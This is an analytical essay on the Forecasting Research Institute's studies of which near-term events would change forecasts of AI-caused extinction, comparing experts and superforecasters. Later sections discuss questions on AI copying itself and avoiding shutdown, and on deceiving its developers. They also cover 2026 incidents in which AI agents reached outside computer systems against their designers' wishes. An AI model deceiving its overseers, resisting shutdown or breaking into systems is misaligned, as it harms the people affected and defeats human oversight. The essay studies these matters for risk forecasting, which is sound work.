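McCaslin and colleagues present the comparison as a demonstration of the method and don't claim it shows that forecasting platforms perform badly. They advise against treating the results as decisive and expect that more participants would change them significantly. They say it "should not be surprising" that people who deliberately look for informative questions find more of them. Of the five most popular questions on Metaculus in July 2024, they thought only one, about when AI would win gold at the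 International Mathematical Olympiad, was interesting mainly as a sign of something more important.

This is fair to the platforms, but it leaves open whether anyone copying the method needs to do the interviews. If platform questions score low because nobody was trying to make them informative, a few experienced question writers told to look for events that would change a forecast of extinction might do as well without interviewing anyone. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that platforms could produce equally good questions if they rewarded people for informative ones.

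The comparison also can't show which part of FRI's process helped. The interviewees supplied the ideas, the writers adjusted thresholds to make the answers uncertain, and the screening removed weak questions. Platform questions didn't go through these steps. One of them, on whether Americans will consider AI a bigger existential risk than climate change, had the single criterion "Will be decided subjectively unless I see a poll on this". POM VOI doesn't directly measure the clarity of criteria, so the scores may understate the value of FRI's writing in that respect.

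### Whether the interviews covered new ground

Interview questions that covered subjects the platforms neglect would be useful even if they were no more informative on average. FRI compared all 75 interview questions with the 265 platform questions. Three staff members each made their own list of categories, and FRI used a statistical technique to merge the lists into four categories. Most interview questions fell into more than one category, so the percentages below are shares of all category labels.

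| Category | Interview questions | Platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and investment ("acceleration") | 36% | 48% |
| Social, political and economic matters | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Harm caused by AI | 20% | 7% |

The difference in coverage is larger when counted by question. A third of the interview questions were at least partly about harm, compared with a tenth of the platform questions. The platforms still had slightly more such questions in total (27 versus 25), so someone looking for them could have found plenty without an interview.

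McCaslin and colleagues suggest that forecasting platforms may underrepresent expert priorities. They think ordinary users may lack the knowledge to think of some questions, while experts have little reason to contribute. Reputation points are a poor reward for a senior researcher's time, and learning the site takes effort. But most of the experts in this study already thought the risk of extinction was above 10%, and 15 of the 21 named signs of progress or failure in alignment. The table therefore shows what people worried about extinction would add to the platforms rather than what AI experts in general find missing.

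FRI also checked whether the interview questions were new within a subject. Tegan McCaslin, the study's lead author, compared the alignment questions with similar ones from the platforms. She rated each interviewee's original prompt from 0, if a single platform question fully captured it, to 1, if none captured any of it. A platform question captured all or most of the idea in only two of her 31 ratings, part of it in twelve, little of it in twelve, and none of it in five. The average rating was 0.67.

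The prompt that scored 0 was about an AI accident that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $1 billion, which is nearly the same as the malfunction question that nobody rated. A prompt about the next generation of machine learning researchers having an "alignment-friendly culture" scored 1, and the closest platform question was whether experts in 2050 will think that concern about AI risk in the 2020s was justified. The platforms had especially few questions about how AI developers see alignment work or about AI seeking power.

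McCaslin then rated the finished questions separately, and the average was almost the same, 0.71. However, the two ratings matched for only about 40% of the questions. Turning the prompts into questions made some ideas more distinctive and a roughly equal number less so, so the similar averages don't show that the writers preserved whatever was original in the prompts.

These ratings are the weakest part of the comparison, and FRI calls them highly subjective. McCaslin made them all, and she had helped design the method, conducted many of the interviews and written some of the questions. FRI also chose alignment because the two sets clearly differed in that category, so the result probably overstates how original the interview questions outside that category were. McCaslin also compared prompts only with platform questions in the alignment category. For example, she matched a prompt about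 the arrival of AI that can plan strategically with a question about AI escaping containment, and judged the prompt mostly new. The question on human-machine parity, which is about capabilities, may have been a closer match.

An original question isn't necessarily an informative one, either. "No aligned AGI" belongs to this alignment set, and the superforecasters gave it only 0.37%.

### What happened when FRI posted its questions

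McCaslin and colleagues suspected that their long, technical questions would be less fun to forecast. Even an informative question is of little use to a policymaker if nobody answers it. As a simple test, FRI posted five questions on Metaculus and Manifold in August 2024: the extinction question and the four indicator questions with the superforecasters' highest averages.

The extinction question on Metaculus, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024), had 76 forecasters and nine comments by late October 2025. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), which opened on the same site three weeks earlier, had 142 forecasters by about the same date. That question belonged to a series that already included two of the site's five most popular questions, so its larger audience may have little to do with how FRI worded the 2100 question.

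The indicator questions had fewer forecasters than the popular Metaculus questions that FRI had used for comparison, which had hundreds each but had been open for longer. The revenue question, *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024), had 29 forecasters and no comments in November 2025. *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 forecasters in January 2025.

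| Question | Metaculus forecasters | Metaculus forecast | Superforecasters in FRI's study | Experts in FRI's study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 76 (October 2025) | 2% | 0.25% | 16.8% |
| Deep learning revenue | 29 (November 2025) | 40% | 33% | 17% |
| Administrative disempowerment | 16 (January 2025) | 7.9% | 16% | 37% |
| Power-seeking behavior | 12 (October 2024) | 70% | 38% | 54% |

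With so few participants, the forecasts are easy to move. The revenue forecast had changed by 20 percentage points in a week. A headline figure can also hide wide disagreement among forecasters. In January 2025, when the extinction question had 44 forecasters, Metaculus showed a median of 1% but a mean of 19.1%, so a sizeable minority must have given very high probabilities. Metaculus users seem to be divided in much the same way as FRI's two groups.

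The table leaves out the mass-death question because FRI changed it for the platforms. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance that both the deaths and an inadequate response would occur. In the Metaculus version, *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), forecasters estimate only the chance of an inadequate response if the deaths occur. In October 2025, 34 forecasters put that chance at 80%. That figure doesn't show how likely the deaths are, so it isn't enough to calculate the value of FRI's original question.

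The Forecasting Research Institute expected to get more data as people forecast on the public versions. To calculate VOI, it needs forecasts of extinction for both answers to each indicator question, but only two people had traded on the Manifold market for these forecasts by May 2026. The separate markets for the indicator questions also had few traders, with five on the disempowerment question in December 2025 and three on the revenue question in April 2025, according to Manifold's disempowerment and revenue pages.

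The resulting prices are inconsistent. The weighted average of the two conditional forecasts should be the same for every indicator question, but the chance of extinction implied by Manifold's prices is 7% when calculated from the revenue question, 17% from the disempowerment question and 34% from the power-seeking question. The prices date from different months, which may explain some of the difference, but these markets also have too few traders to make the three figures consistent.

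## What the questions showed about disputes over AI risk and timelines

The best evidence on which events would change people's minds about AI risk still comes from FRI's raters, because the public markets have so few traders. The skeptical superforecasters and the concerned experts rated 13 questions in common, 11 from the interviews and 2 from Metaculus. Their answers hint at why the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%.

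### Where the two rankings agree and differ

The table gives the average POM VOI for seven of these questions, with each question's rank among the 13.

| Question | Resolves by | Superforecasters (rank) | Experts (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment warning shot | 2030 | 3.55% (1) | 1.26% (5) |
| Power-seeking behavior warning shot | 2050 | 1.59% (3) | 3.00% (4) |
| High AI investment, low safety indicators | 2070 | 0.54% (6) | 10.19% (2) |
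| No aligned AGI | 2070 | 0.37% (7) | 14.71% (1) |
| Human-machine intelligence parity | 2040 | 0.14% (12) | 4.19% (3) |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible | 2030 | 1.37% (4) | 0.18% (12) |
| AI autonomous purchasing | 2030 | 0.02% (13) | 0.98% (7) |

The top three rows are the questions that both groups ranked in the top half. McCaslin and colleagues describe the groups as nearly opposed on the other four, but that is true only of the parity and pathogen questions, which one group ranked third or fourth and the other ranked twelfth. The experts ranked "No aligned AGI" first, while the superforecasters ranked it seventh, the middle of their list. The superforecasters ranked "AI autonomous purchasing" last, and the experts ranked it in the middle.

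The two groups agree most firmly on the power-seeking question, which ranked first among the superforecasters and second among the experts by z-score. The case for "High AI investment, low safety indicators" is weaker. The superforecasters expected its answer to remove only about half a percent of their uncertainty, and it ranked eighth by z-score among the experts, so a few very high scores probably explain its second place. The disempowerment question's result also depends partly on one person in each group, the superforecaster who scored it at 25% and an expert who gave the event a 5% chance but would triple their forecast of extinction if it happened, though the other experts also rated the question fairly well.

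If a panel decided that cheap extinction-level pathogens were feasible, the superforecasters' forecasts would nearly double on average, while the experts' would fall by a fifth. One possible reason is that such a pathogen might let people destroy humanity without much help from AI, leaving less chance for AI to do it. But only five experts rated the pathogen question, so the fall may be due to chance.

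The same caution applies to the whole table. The two questions that came closest to differing significantly were "No aligned AGI" (14.71%) and "Less prosocial behavior / failing institutions" (0.25%), both among the experts. Even their difference had a p-value of .638 after correcting for multiple comparisons. The superforecasters' scores had also shifted considerably between rounds, and people within each group disagreed widely. McCaslin and colleagues accept that noise could explain the differences between the groups.

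### Harm, alignment and capabilities

In FRI's interpretation, both groups learn from concrete harm caused by AI, while mainly the experts learn from whether alignment succeeds. The interviews fit this, with 15 of the 21 experts naming an indicator of alignment and ten naming a concrete harm. All three superforecasters interviewed named a harm.

The experts also cared about capabilities. They ranked human-machine parity third overall and "AI autonomous purchasing" second among the questions for 2030. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this preference in one part of their report, but elsewhere they suggest that governments may be giving too much weight to capabilities and investment as signals of existential risk. The experts' scores don't support that suggestion. The superforecasters' scores support it only partly, because the superforecasters had little interest in parity or purchasing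 but ranked "Deep learning revenue" second of the 13 questions.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the groups may disagree about how hard alignment will be. In their experience, skeptics tend to see alignment as a technical problem like others people have solved, and expect workable solutions to arrive when needed. The forecasts for "High AI investment, low safety indicators", which combines heavy spending, very difficult alignment and political neglect, complicate this explanation. The superforecasters gave this outcome a 38% chance, twice the experts' 19%. If it happened, the superforecasters' forecasts of extinction would rise by a factor of only 1.3 on average, compared with 4.2 for the experts.

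The superforecasters' low forecasts don't seem to depend on alignment looking easy. Even if experts were still struggling with it in 2070, the superforecasters would be almost as confident that humanity would survive. That points to a dispute over whether a badly aligned system would try to kill everyone and whether it could.

Training could also explain the difference. Every skeptic was a superforecaster, and people who forecast for a living may distrust indicators that have never preceded a disaster. To separate these explanations, worried superforecasters and unworried AI researchers would have to rate the same questions.

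### The experts learned most from distant dates

On average, the experts expected a question for 2050 to 2070 to remove 5.9% of their uncertainty about extinction, and a question for 2030 to remove only 0.63% (p = .043). They considered the two sets of events about equally likely, at 44% and 42%, but a "yes" would multiply their forecasts by an average of 1.8 for the later questions and 1.2 for the earlier ones. The superforecasters expected almost the same reduction in uncertainty from both sets, with averages of 1.5% and 1.2% for the interview questions.

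McCaslin and colleagues think the experts' result is genuine, and it remains when they leave out any single question or respondent. Still, two questions, "No aligned AGI" and "High AI investment, low safety indicators", account for nearly four-fifths of the later total. Without both, the later average would be about 2%, which is still three times the average for 2030. However, FRI made the comparison in both groups, and the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for two tests.

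If the difference is real, it is awkward for a method meant to find early warnings, because someone who waits until 2070 to learn whether alignment has worked will have little time left to act. Part of the score for "No aligned AGI" may also arise because the question includes the outcome it is supposed to predict. If AI killed everyone in 2055, nobody would be left to certify an aligned AGI in 2070, so the question, read literally, would resolve "yes". An expert who puts much of the risk before 2070 would then have to count those worlds when forecasting extinction given a "yes".

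### Asking opponents to find the questions together

An interview can reveal what would change one person's mind, but it doesn't test whether the same event would bring that person closer to someone who disagrees. In April and May 2023, a few months before its main survey, FRI tried a more direct approach called an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together and try to agree in advance on what evidence would move each of them toward the other's position. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. They later published a version in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

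The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put AI-caused extinction below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at FRI's funder, Open Philanthropy. Several had good public forecasting records. Opinion therefore matched profession slightly less closely in these groups than in those of the conditional trees study.

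Their ultimate question was also broader than extinction. It was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive.

The work took eight weeks. The skeptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Participants argued on an online forum, where moderators set up discussions on the main points of dispute. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

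FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and also considered cruxes that experts had proposed in the conditional trees interviews. FRI turned 33 of the most promising ideas into questions for "flash" forecasts that took about ten minutes each, then selected four for forecasts that took about an hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

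### How little the forecasts moved

| Forecast of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The two groups' medians moved slightly closer together, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three said that governments or the public had started to take AI risk more seriously in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. One had thought more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that stopped short of it, and the last gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the group's average fell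 even though its median rose.

Critics of the XPT had suggested that its two sides failed to converge because they hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this at the end of the project by asking participants to list the best arguments on each side. The lists mostly matched, which the researchers take as moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem.

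Still, each side seems to have understood the other's arguments better than the other's starting assumptions. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that when the skeptics summarized the concerned group's case, they left out its first argument, that *survival* would require many things to go right. The concerned group, in turn, did not include the skeptics' claim that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction among their main arguments, although a couple of its members mentioned doubts about very rapid economic growth.

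Such a modest result isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, though many came to understand in more detail where each theory applied. FRI's participants had a harder task, because no experiment they could run in eight weeks would show what AI will do by 2100.

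### Why the best question would close only a twentieth of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues compared pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. One of the strongest questions was whether the evaluation group METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of a little over 5%.

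Both answers contribute to this. Many skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, so a "yes" would raise their forecasts. A "no" would reassure the concerned participants, because AI would have advanced for several more years without showing these abilities.

The small size of the effect is informative about the dispute, because two people can expect a question to narrow the gap between their forecasts only if they disagree about its answer. Each person's current forecast is the average of their two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If they both give an event the same chance and one answer would bring them closer together, the other must push them far enough apart that the expected gap is no smaller.

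If two people disagree about how likely an event is, learning whether it happens can end their disagreement about catastrophe. Suppose both would put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if the event happened by 2030 and at zero if it didn't. One gives the event an 80% chance and the other gives it 1%, so their forecasts of catastrophe are 24% and 0.3%. Once they know whether it happened, they will give the same forecast, either 30% or zero.

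The example shows that people can disagree a lot because they expect different answers to one important question. A large disagreement therefore doesn't imply that they are unlikely to find a single question that would bring them much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) suggests that it does, because if such a question existed they would already disagree less. FRI's participants found no such question among the 33 they tested, which suggests that most of their dispute isn't about what will happen by 2030.

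The effect may also have been small because there were better questions to ask, or because participants imagined different events when reading the same question. For example, when asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a minor incident that only technically meets the criteria.

Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes the skeptics' changes look very small. If the median skeptic's forecast rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, it would close less than one point of a gap of more than 20. Someone who starts at 0.1% also can't give more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1% without contradicting themselves. Most of any large narrowing would therefore have to come from concerned participants lowering their forecasts.

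Some near-term questions did matter a good deal to individuals. For at least half the people in each group, one of the questions was at least 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate what this means with two sets of numbers:

| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe today | 25% | 1% |
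| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

By the formula for POM VOI, these questions score about 5% and 9%. Good news would change the concerned participant's forecast, and bad news would change the skeptic's. If both were considering the same event, it would bring their forecasts much closer, but they were usually considering different events. The concerned group's best questions mostly dealt with alignment research, and the skeptics' with lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in capabilities, both popular topics of debate, were weak cruxes.

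This resembles FRI's reading of the conditional trees ratings, but it isn't independent confirmation. All eight superforecasters who rated the tree questions had taken part in the adversarial collaboration, and FRI recruited the concerned experts from its list of candidates for the same project.

One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take a change of mind among colleagues they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. The question is of little use for choosing what to monitor, because it doesn't specify that evidence, though it is sensible for an individual to respond to peers in this way. And if everyone waited for their peers to change their minds first, the answer would be "no" whatever happened with AI.

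### Joint work compared with separate interviews

In one of the two projects, interviewees name events that would change their own forecasts, and FRI scores the questions by VOI. In the other, pairs of opponents look for events that would bring their forecasts closer together, so the relevant score is the value of discrimination (VOD), the expected fall in their disagreement. A question can have a high VOI but a low VOD. For example, an AI disaster might alarm both sides so much that their forecasts rise together. Some answers would leave people further apart, and Rosenberg and colleagues call a question with that expected effect a "divergent crux".

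Opponents who talk directly can also object to each other's questions. An expert in an interview may propose an event that seems decisive without learning that skeptics would consider it unimportant. In a call with a skeptic, the expert finds out immediately, and the two can look for a version that would matter to both. But these calls may steer people toward questions they can agree to discuss and away from their own greatest concerns. The confidential one-on-one interviews put less pressure on anyone to compromise.

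The joint project also took far more of its participants' time. Judging by the median hours, the 22 participants spent roughly 1,200 hours on it in total, whereas FRI's 24 interviews took about an hour each. Later surveys added to the time spent on the trees, but the superforecasters' 13 main questions took only about four hours per person.

FRI hasn't shown which approach finds better questions. The projects screened ideas differently, and their scores aren't directly comparable because they used different ultimate questions. The two approaches could work well in sequence, with interviews collecting a wide range of events and pairs of opponents then testing the most promising ones. Neither project measured how the 2030 cruxes in the adversarial collaboration overlap, so nobody can add their separate effects to find how much of the gap they would close together.

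### What the two sides expected after 2030

The participants agreed more about the distant future than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the two groups disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median skeptic said 2450.

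The median skeptic gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the world's population because of misaligned AI, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree less when the forecast covers a longer period and a wider range of harms.

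This comparison changes both the period and the range of harms, so we can't tell from it how much each contributes. Participants also forecast whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the medians were 1% and 32%. Counting disasters that leave many survivors therefore did little to close the gap while the deadline stayed at 2100. The longer period probably matters more, although the thousand-year question also counted misery without mass death.

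Many of the skeptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high, and one argued that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance. On that view, the two sides could support similar precautions even if their forecasts differed widely.

Some of the remaining dispute was about which outcome to treat as the default. Skeptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, and argued that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct. Concerned participants started from the fate of large mammals after humans spread across the continents, and argued that humanity would survive only if many separate things went right. Multiplying several probabilities together makes either outcome look unlikely, so the forecast depends heavily on the starting point. An indicator for 2030 can hardly settle which default is right if both sides can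 fit the result into their original view.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found the concerned group more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary disagreed about what this meant. One argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory, so the difference may come from the group's position rather than a general taste for theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when the case requires them, and that their failure to persuade good forecasters should count against them. A third asked whether the concerned participants reason this way about other subjects. If they do it only for AI, it may be special pleading. FRI hopes to test this by studying other disputes.

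### What the study can say about timelines

The conditional trees study doesn't show when people expect advanced AI or what would change their minds about it. Its ultimate question was about extinction, and although FRI wanted interviewees with both short and long timelines, it didn't ask them for a date. The dates interviewees chose for their trees hint at their timelines. Half of the events for the second date were set for 2040 or earlier, although the default was 2050. But someone might choose an earlier date because they expect AI soon or because nearer events are easier to imagine.

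The capabilities questions provide the most direct evidence on timing. The table gives the average chance of each event and its average relative risk.

| Event | Superforecasters' chance | Experts' chance | Superforecasters' relative risk | Experts' relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer passes the Turing test in the bet, by 2030 | 43% | 57% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| AI autonomous purchasing, by 2030 | 35% | 54% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
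| Human-machine intelligence parity, by 2040 | 53% | 60% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| AI does top executives' jobs, or research productivity exceeds its 1930 level, by 2050 | 21% | 46% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The experts thought all four events were more likely than the superforecasters did, but the differences are much too small to explain why the experts' average forecast of extinction was 67 times as high. Even if extinction were impossible without parity by 2040, and the groups agreed about the danger once parity arrived, the experts' forecast would be only 60/53, or about 1.13, times the superforecasters'. This ratio is approximate because FRI averaged the two groups' probabilities for the later questions in different ways, but no plausible correction would bring it near 67.

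Timing did seem to matter to the experts in another way. Someone with their average figures would raise a forecast of extinction from 16.8% to about 23.5% if machines reached parity by 2040, and lower it to about 6.7% if they didn't. The lower forecast could reflect a belief that slower progress gives people time to make AI safe. It could also follow from the deadline, since AI that arrives later has fewer years to cause extinction before 2100. The survey can't separate these reasons. Parity by 2040 made no difference to the average superforecaster's forecast.

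The study scored questions only as indicators of extinction, so a question with a low score could still be a good guide to timelines. The superforecasters scored the question about AI making a high-quality film in 2028 at 0.00%, but they might learn a good deal about the speed of progress from such a film. Conversely, a breakthrough in alignment could greatly lower someone's forecast of extinction without changing when they expect AGI. To find cruxes about timelines, researchers would have to make the arrival of AGI by a certain date the ultimate question, then repeat the interviews and ratings.

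### FRI's later panel

FRI now tracks expectations about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the problem that such a panel addresses. A 2018 survey gave a median date of 2061 for AGI, and a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave 2047. The change might reflect real progress or an old habit of placing AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away. Questioning the same people repeatedly can show who changed their forecasts after new evidence, and may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

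Repeated forecasts alone don't show why an expert's view changed. If an expert's date for AGI moves from 2050 to 2040 between two surveys, any of dozens of events in between could explain the change. With a conditional question, the expert estimates in advance how much a specific event would change the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute lists its expert panels and its conditional forecasts about policy as separate parts of its work. These descriptions don't make clear whether LEAP has also included conditional questions, either in its June 2026 release on timelines or in other surveys.

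The panel would be a good place to test whether members change their forecasts as much as they say they will. In one survey, they could say how much a particular event in the following year would change their forecasts of AGI or extinction. They could forecast again in a later survey, once the event had or hadn't happened. That would allow the check years before FRI's 2030 questions do.

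## How the 2030 questions stand against events up to late 2026

A finished tree is useful only if someone keeps checking its questions against events. McCaslin and colleagues propose to survey the original forecasters again from 2030, when the earliest questions in their main survey come due. But anyone can already compare the questions' criteria with events, and as of October 2026 several of the answers depend more on how the questions are worded than on what AI has done.

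### What the re-survey would compare

The forecaster in the earlier example puts extinction at 2% and expects to move to 5% if an event happens and 1% if it doesn't. If the event happens and the forecaster still says 2% in 2030, they may have misjudged how they would react, or something else may have reassured them in the meantime. P(U|c) assumes only that c has happened, but the forecaster in 2030 will also know what else has happened since 2023. These other influences can be large, as two of the superforecasters had roughly quadrupled their forecasts by early 2024, before any of the questions came due.

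One way around this is to compare respondents with each other. If an event happens that some said would triple their forecast and others said would change nothing, the first group's forecasts should rise by more, even though both groups will have seen much the same news by 2030. That comparison needs many more people than FRI surveyed.

It would also help to ask forecasters about an event soon after it happens. A question can resolve "yes" at any time before its deadline, though it usually can't resolve "no" until then. If an event happens in 2026 and FRI asks about it in 2030, its effect will be harder to separate from that of four years of other news.

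The passage of time alone should also lower the forecasts a little by 2030. A forecaster who spread the risk evenly from July 2023 to 2100 would have about 8% less risk remaining by January 2030. That drop is small compared with a predicted doubling, but as large as the changes some respondents predicted for the weaker questions.

In the superforecasters' four-question tree, only the disempowerment and pathogen questions have a 2030 deadline. The other two run to 2050. Once the 2030 questions resolve, FRI can combine the four scenarios that remain possible, as it did for its simplified tree. It already has the numbers to calculate in advance what forecast each person's answers imply for each possible pair of results.

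### Two questions that come due before 2030

FRI's full list of questions has some earlier dates. One interviewee's event for 2026 was that AI systems would be helping to develop AI systems, or using AI tools to expand their own capabilities. The finished question resolves "yes" if at least two of these are true:

- Journals in the top half by impact factor have published at least three academic review articles generated solely by AI.
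- At least three apps written solely by AI are in commercial use.
- More than 70% of the authors of the most-cited mechanical engineering articles of 2025 say they couldn't do their current research without AI.

None of these is about AI developing AI. The question could resolve "yes" because of some review articles and a few simple apps, even if the expert's event had not happened. It could also fail to resolve "yes" when a laboratory uses AI for much of its own research, because nobody has surveyed any mechanical engineers. The word "solely" is also hard to apply, because a person usually decides what the app should do.

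The next deadline is June 30, 2027, for the platform question that scored highest with the superforecasters. The question is whether OpenAI will announce by then that it has solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. An announcement would resolve the question "yes" even if most researchers disagreed with it.

### Deception and power-seeking after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI laboratories' agents reached external computer systems. These incidents resemble what several of FRI's interviewees worried about, and they are relevant to two of the questions.

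"Deceptive AI warning shot" has a deadline of 2030 and three alternatives:

- A system from one of the top three laboratories does something its designers didn't intend, and an inquiry by the company, a government or an independent regulator finds that it deceived its developers or deployers, or may have done so.
- Such a system causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plan from people or deceiving them about it.
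- A top laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems engaged in "deceptive" behavior, "intentional misrepresentation" of its goals, or something equivalent.

If an agent reaches an outside system against its designers' wishes and this sets off a company inquiry, the incident meets most of the first alternative. The investigators must also find deception, though they need only find that the system *may* have been deceptive, and FRI's definition includes passive concealment. The deception has to be aimed at the developers or deployers, so tricking the owner of the outside system isn't enough. An alarming incident can therefore fail to meet this requirement if the agent broke in but left a full record for its developers to read.

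The third alternative is much easier to meet because it requires no damage, inquiry or deployment. A laboratory could satisfy it by reporting that a model lied in a test designed to see whether it would. In the expert's original event, a *deployed* system does something bad or deceptive and a fault analysis shows that it wasn't a mistake. FRI's short summary of the question also mentions "a costly incident", which neither the first nor the third alternative requires. Of the questions considered here, this one looks closest to a "yes", but it could resolve that way without the kind of event the expert had in mind.

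The criteria for "Power-seeking behavior warning shot" include autonomous hacking, and an incident of this kind could well satisfy that part. It is debatable whether an agent hacks "autonomously" if its developers told it to attack a practice target and it attacked a real one instead. The $5 million cost condition is unlikely to exclude a leading laboratory's best models.

The unclear part is whether the developers tried to "disable or destroy" the system. Suppose a laboratory stops the running agents, cuts off their access and keeps the model for further work. It has disabled those copies, but not obviously the system. If stopping a run is enough, almost any serious incident will produce a "yes". If the developers have to retire the model permanently, they can avoid a "yes" by adding safeguards and continuing to use it. FRI's wording allows either reading, and the deadline is 2050, so nobody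 has to decide soon.

Whoever decides the question should record which behavior led to the answer, because someone who was picturing an AI that seizes weapons need not be alarmed by a break-in to a website.

### Revenue and purchasing

The "Deep learning revenue" question resolves "yes" if revenue at least doubles over each two-year period between 2023 and 2030, which means average growth of about 41% a year. The figures must come from at least one of four named market research organizations, so high sales at a few AI companies don't count directly. One of the four is listed as "BBC Research", probably an error for BCC Research.

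The word "each" makes the question stricter than it looks. In this made-up example, revenue grows elevenfold in six years, although three doublings would only require it to grow eightfold:

| Year | Revenue | Change over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $10 billion | |
| 2025 | $30 billion | × 3 |
| 2027 | $50 billion | × 1.7 |
| 2029 | $110 billion | × 2.2 |

The answer is still "no", because revenue didn't double between 2025 and 2027. Rapid early growth makes a "yes" harder, since revenue then has to double from a larger base. The superforecasters said that a "yes" would multiply their forecasts by 2.5 on average, so a "no" should reassure many of them, though presumably not if the industry had grown elevenfold.

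By late 2026, only the period from 2023 to 2025 has ended with full-year figures. One period without a doubling can resolve the question as "no" early, but it can't resolve as "yes" until the last period ends. Whether it has already failed depends on which market research firm's estimate the resolver uses, because firms can disagree about what counts as deep learning. The criteria don't specify whether one firm has to report every doubling or whether a resolver can take the best figure for each period.

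The purchasing question is harder to judge from news reports. The easiest way to meet its conditions is for AI products "designed to autonomously make complex, novel purchasing decisions" to have a million users. A shopping assistant that compares prices and waits for the customer's approval probably doesn't qualify, because the customer makes the decision. A program that reorders printer paper acts alone, but the decision is neither complex nor novel. The difficult case is a general chatbot that has an enormous number of users and can also buy things. FRI doesn't say whether to count all its users or only those who let it shop, and the two counts could differ by a factor of a hundred.

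The other alternatives depend on an executive's statement or a survey. If there is neither, companies could hand over most of their purchasing to AI and it would not count toward the question.

### The Turing test bet

The popular Metaculus question about a Turing test has the clearest resolver of the five. It resolves "yes" if the Long Now Foundation declares that the inventor Ray Kurzweil has won his bet against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

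In each trial of the test, three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate. That makes 24 hours of interviews per trial, and a session has at least three trials. A chatbot that fools strangers in five-minute conversations hasn't passed this test. Even a much more capable chatbot couldn't pass until a committee had appointed the judges and the human candidates and held the session.

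So the question can stay open for years after the ability exists. This matters little for extinction forecasts, since neither group found the question informative. But "Human-machine intelligence parity", which the experts ranked third, also depends on an elaborate exam, and it resolves as ambiguous if nobody holds one. Following several ordinary measures would be a better way to tell whether machines have caught up with people than waiting for either question to resolve.

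### How well forecasters anticipated AI progress

A tree also depends on P(c), and the Forecasting Research Institute has some evidence on how well people estimate the chances of near-term AI events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines the 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress.

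The summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
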